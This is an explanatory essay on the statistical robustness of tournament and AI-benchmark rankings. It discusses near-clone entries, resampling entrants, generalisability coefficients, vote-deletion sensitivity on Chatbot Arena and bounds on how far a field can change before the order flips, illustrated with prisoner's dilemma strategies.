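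Two entries are probably near-clones if they score about the same against every opponent and every opponent scores about the same against them. The reader has to choose how close the scores must be, so it helps to try two or three thresholds. The reader can't rely on names to spot clones. In an early version of the study that the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology summarised, Glynatsi and Knight ran thousands of tournaments before they noticed that two of their leading strategies, EasyGo and Fool Me Forever, were the same program.

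Equal payoffs can also mislead a reader into thinking that two programs follow the same strategy. Always-cooperate and tit for tat, for example, have identical payoffs in a table with no defectors. A reader could tell them apart only by their code or by their moves against a program that defects.

The reader must then decide how much each group counts. Hernández-Orallo describes a method for benchmarks in which an examiner tests the same number of problems from each group and weights each group's results by its size. This reduces testing but restores the original weights, so a strategy that many people entered still counts many times. Equal weights remove that effect, but they are a poor choice if the strategy is also common in use.

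Near-clones can change a ranking even if they never win. When models are ranked by average win rate, an evaluator can raise one model's place by adding many others that are slightly weaker than it, according to work by Perlitz and colleagues cited in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

### Match noise and the choice of entrants

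Many rankings come with margins of error, but these usually cover only match noise, meaning luck in individual matches. The common method, the bootstrap, recalculates the ranking many times, each time using a new set of matches drawn at random from the log. Each set is as large as the original and can include the same match more than once.

Three papers resample results but keep the entrants the same. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates language-model agents in games, resamples match outcomes 500 times, drawing separately within each pair of agents. *Game Arena* (2026) also resamples match outcomes, and *Competitions in AI* (2023) resamples a competition's runs 10,000 times.

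Margins of error are still useful. *SWE-Duel* (2026) ranks 11 coding agents and uses 1,000 resamples to give each a 95 per cent interval for its rank. The leader's interval runs from 1st to 5th, and no two neighbours in the ranking are distinguishable. A reader who saw only the order of finish would have too much confidence in it, even as a ranking of those 11 agents.

More matches shrink these intervals. Harper and colleagues repeated a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, which makes the error from luck about 224 times smaller than in a single run. But every repetition used the same 176 strategies, so the results measure very precisely how each strategy did in that field, but not how it would do in a different one.

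The five-entry example has no match noise, because none of its programs chooses at random. A bootstrap over matches alone would therefore show no uncertainty in tit for tat's lead. To see how much the lead depends on which programs entered, a reader can resample the entrants too.

1. Draw as many entries as the field had, at random and allowing repeats.
2. Use the payoff table to average each original entry's score against the entries drawn. An opponent drawn twice counts twice.
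3. If luck affects the matches, also resample the matches within each pair.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and count how often each entry comes out ahead.

Always-defect finishes ahead of tit for tat in 20 per cent of the fields resampled from the five-entry field. If the original field had 50 entries in the same proportions, it would do so in less than 1 per cent.

### When resampling entrants is informative

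Resampling treats the entrants as random draws from a larger population, and its results apply only to that population. Only random variation in the matches matters for deciding who won the event, because its field is fixed. Resampling students' programs may give a precise estimate, but that estimate doesn't show how an agent will do with a company's suppliers, who are a different population.

Resampling also requires each entrant to be a separate draw. In the 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament, about half of the 223 programs came from the Southampton team. If we resampled individual programs, Southampton's share would stay between about 44 and 57 per cent in 95 per cent of the fields, and the rank of its leading program would look secure. More than a third of the fields would have no Southampton programs if we resampled teams instead. Resampling teams is better because the Southampton team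 made a single decision to enter.

Glynatsi and Knight drew 11,420 random fields from 195 strategies to avoid relying on a single field. The fields had between 3 and 195 members, and each played four kinds of tournament. The researchers scaled each strategy's rank from 0 for first to 1 for last. Tit for tat's median rank in the standard tournaments was 0.34. The best strategy, which machine learning had produced, had a median of 0.007.

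They conclude that the leading strategies do well in any standard tournament "regardless of the opponents". This is well supported for opponents from the same library. But 10 of the top 15 strategies had been trained against that library, and running more tournaments with opponents drawn from it can't show how the leading strategies would do against other opponents.

The same study shows how much the choice of population matters. In its noisy tournaments, the chance of an error on each move ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. A strategy called Grumpy came first across the whole range, but it was not in the top 15 when the researchers looked only at tournaments with a chance below 50 per cent, the more realistic half.

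Researchers can also sample opponents when a full round robin would take too long. *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games* (2024) tested 60 versions of one game-playing method in 1,494 games, matching each version with randomly chosen opponents for a total of 268,386 plays. Random matching gives a fair estimate of how each version does against the pool, but the pool contained only those 60 versions and a random player, so it is a narrow sample of game-playing programs.

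### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory, which comes from educational testing, lets a reader compare the effect of adding matches with the effect of adding opponents. It divides the variation in scores into a part that should persist under new conditions and a part that should not. *AI Cartography* (2026) defines the generalisability coefficient as the first part divided by the total. A value near 1 means a new sample of conditions would give much the same ranking.

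Suppose that every entry plays $m$ matches against each of the same $n$ opponents. Let $\sigma_a^2$ be the variance in the entries' general strength, $\sigma_c^2$ the variance from particular pairings, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance from luck in one match. The coefficient is then

$$G=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_c^2/n+\sigma_e^2/(nm)}.$$

Extra matches reduce only the last term. The table shows the result if $\sigma_a^2$ is 4 and the other two variances are 36 each.

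| Opponents | Matches against each | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0.69 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.92 |

Here, one match against each of 40 opponents is as informative as unlimited matches against 20. Hernández-Orallo makes a similar point about fixed tests, that trying 200 problems once each gives more information than trying 20 problems ten times each.

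Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to leaderboards for 22 benchmarks on which agents work alone. The conditions that varied were tasks and scaffolds instead of opponents. On the nine benchmarks they examined most closely, the coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems (each a model with a particular scaffold), and between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models.

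Unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised the second set of figures by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the coefficient would have gone from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected figure from 0.44 to 0.75. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds, but the limit on what more tasks of the same kind can add follows from the formula.

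Hardy and colleagues also tested their method by comparing two rankings of the models with results from four other benchmarks. The mean rank correlation with those results was 0.46 for a ranking based on plain average scores and 0.79 for one based on their estimates of each model's general strength. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models.

Nobody appears to have published such an analysis with opponents as the changing condition. It would need a reasonably large field, because estimates from a few entrants are imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a coefficient of 0.25 for the safety scores of no more than six models, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.88. The interval came from resampling the models 10,000 times, and more resamples could not have narrowed it much because they reuse the same few models.

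### Dropping a few votes

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes they would have to delete to change the leader on leaderboards that use the Bradley–Terry model. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, deletes the votes that most support the current order, and recalculates the scores to confirm that the order has changed. It can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order if deleted.

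| Data | Results deleted to change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, judged by a language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved it above another version of GPT-4. A loss to a much weaker model lowers a Bradley–Terry score more than a loss to an equal one, so a few unexpected losses to weak models can decide the order of top models with close scores.

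The result mainly shows that the two leaders were almost tied, not that the whole leaderboard is unreliable. The method searches for the most damaging votes, and losing two votes at random would rarely matter. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. It also has only six models, whose scores may be further apart.

Huang and colleagues delete votes but keep all the models. To test whether a ranking depends on its field, a reader could instead delete every vote that involves one model, recalculate the scores, and repeat this for each model.

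### How far can the field change before the order does?

The payoff table also gives a simple guarantee. Let $p_j$ and $q_j$ be entry $j$'s shares in two fields. The distance between the fields is

$$\delta=\tfrac12\sum_j|p_j-q_j|,$$

which is the share of one field that has to change to produce the other. Removing one of $n$ equally weighted entries, for example, moves the field by $1/n$.

Now take two entries, $i$ and $k$, and let $d_j=u_{ij}-u_{kj}$ be the difference between their payoffs against opponent $j$. The gap between their scores in field $p$ is $D_p=\sum_j p_jd_j$, so

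$$D_q-D_p=\sum_j(q_j-p_j)\,d_j.$$

The shares that grow do so by $\delta$ in total, and the shares that shrink lose the same amount. The gap changes most if all the growth goes to the opponent with the lowest $d_j$ and all the loss comes from the one with the highest, or the reverse. Therefore

$$|D_q-D_p|\le\delta\,\big(\max_j d_j-\min_j d_j\big).$$

The order of the two entries can't change if the new field is closer than the original gap divided by this range.

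In the 20/20/60 field, tit for tat leads always-defect by 25.8 − 20.4 = 5.4 points. Tit for tat scores 20 points less than always-defect against always-cooperate, 1 point less against always-defect, and 16 points more against tit for tat, a range of 36 points. Since 5.4/36 = 0.15, tit for tat stays ahead if less than 15% of the field switches among these three strategies.

At exactly 0.15, a tie is possible. If we move 15 percentage points from tit for tat to always-cooperate, the field becomes 35 per cent always-cooperate, 20 per cent always-defect and 45 per cent tit for tat, and the last two both score 25.8. Most other changes of the same size reduce tit for tat's lead by less. We would have to move about 32 points from tit for tat to always-defect to produce a tie. Moving all of the 20 per cent who defect to always-cooperate would still leave tit for tat 1.6 points ahead.

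The guarantee is much weaker for Axelrod's first tournament. Tit for tat averaged only 4 points per match more than Tideman and Chieruzzi's program, but it scored 287 more than that program did against Graaskamp's and 4 fewer against Downing's. The range is at least 291, so the order is guaranteed only within a distance of about 0.014. Removing one program from the field of 15 moves the field by 0.067, so the guarantee does not cover even that change.

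### Adding opponents that nobody entered

The guarantee fails for counterparts unlike any entry, because the range includes only payoffs in the table. For example, a strategy called Bully defects first and then does the opposite of what its opponent did last. In ten rounds against Bully, always-defect gets 46 points and tit for tat gets 19. The difference of −27 is outside the original range of −20 to 16.

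If Bully replaces 13 percentage points of tit for tat's share, always-defect leads by 24.6 to 24.4, even though the field has changed by less than 0.15. The rules of a game sometimes allow a broader guarantee. Scores in this ten-round game must be between 0 and 50, so no newcomer can give always-defect an advantage of more than 50 points over tit for tat. Replacing −20 with −50 widens the range to 66, and tit for tat then keeps its lead after any change of less than about 8 per cent of the field, whatever the newcomers do.

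A closer test requires running outside strategies against the entries. Adding a newcomer to a field of $n$ equally weighted entries reverses the order of two of them if the lower-ranked entry outscores the higher-ranked one against the newcomer by more than $n$ times the gap between their average scores. In Knight and colleagues' replay of Axelrod's second tournament, tit for tat led Borufsen's program by 0.017 points per move in a field of 63. To reverse that order, Borufsen's program would have to score about 1.1 points per move more than tit for tat against the newcomer. That is a large difference, but possible when payoffs run from 0 to 5.

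Knight and colleagues had 209 outside strategies, enough for their 79 million altered tournaments. A reader with fewer should choose varied ones, such as programs that never concede, programs that always do, and winners from earlier years. Training an opponent to lower the leader's score and raise its closest rival's also helps, because a leader that stays first against this opponent will probably stay first when ordinary newcomers enter.

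Hernández-Orallo suggests making new opponents by changing the settings of existing ones or by generating programs automatically. Generated programs tend to play badly, so he proposes giving them extra information about the match to make them harder to beat. These opponents are useful for finding an agent's weaknesses but may be unlike any it meets in actual use.

### Starting from a guess about use

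A reader who plans to use an agent can recalculate the scores, replacing each strategy's share of the competition's field with an estimate of its share among the counterparts the agent will meet in deployment. Suppose a company expects half of those counterparts to always cooperate, 10 per cent to always defect and 40 per cent to play tit for tat. Always-defect then scores 31.6, tit for tat 27.9 and always-cooperate 27.

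The company can also use the distance formula to calculate how accurate its guess has to be. Always-defect leads tit for tat by 3.7 points and the range is still 36, so always-defect comes first as long as the guess is wrong about less than roughly 10 per cent of the field. If the guess could be wrong by more than that, the company shouldn't rely on the result.

The company should write down its guess before looking at the table. Otherwise it can easily find weights that favour the agent it already prefers. It should also estimate how much of its business comes from kinds of counterpart that nobody entered, since no reweighting can cover these.

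### What organisers should publish

The most useful thing to publish is the full payoff table, including each entry's score against its own copy. Organisers should also give the number of matches in each cell and how much the results varied. Readers can then recalculate the ranking after removing entries, grouping near-clones, resampling entrants or changing the weights. People can still do all of this for Axelrod's first tournament, 46 years later, because its scores survive.

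A reader who has the entries' code can add new opponents, as Knight and colleagues did for the second tournament. They couldn't replay the original event exactly, so organisers should also keep the tournament software, its settings and the random numbers it used.

Readers need more than the code to rerun an entry that calls a commercial language model, because the company may change or withdraw the model. Some entrants will also refuse to release their code. In both cases, organisers can publish logs of every move or message. Readers can use the logs to recognise near-clones and see why an entry lost, but not to play new matches.

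Readers also need to know how the field came about. Organisers should describe whom they invited, what entrants knew about earlier results, which entries came from the same team and what the prize was. They should list withdrawn and disqualified entries with their results, since a missing entry may have decided who came first. If entrants could test several versions, organisers should also report how many they tested.

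Organisers should also label which scores come from matches against opponents they supplied and which come from matches against other submissions. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) makes this distinction.

Organisers should publish the ranking under several fields, such as the original field, one that gives each group of near-clones equal weight, and one that includes only the stronger half of the entries. They could also report the smallest distance at which the winner might lose its lead, and name any entry whose removal would change the result.
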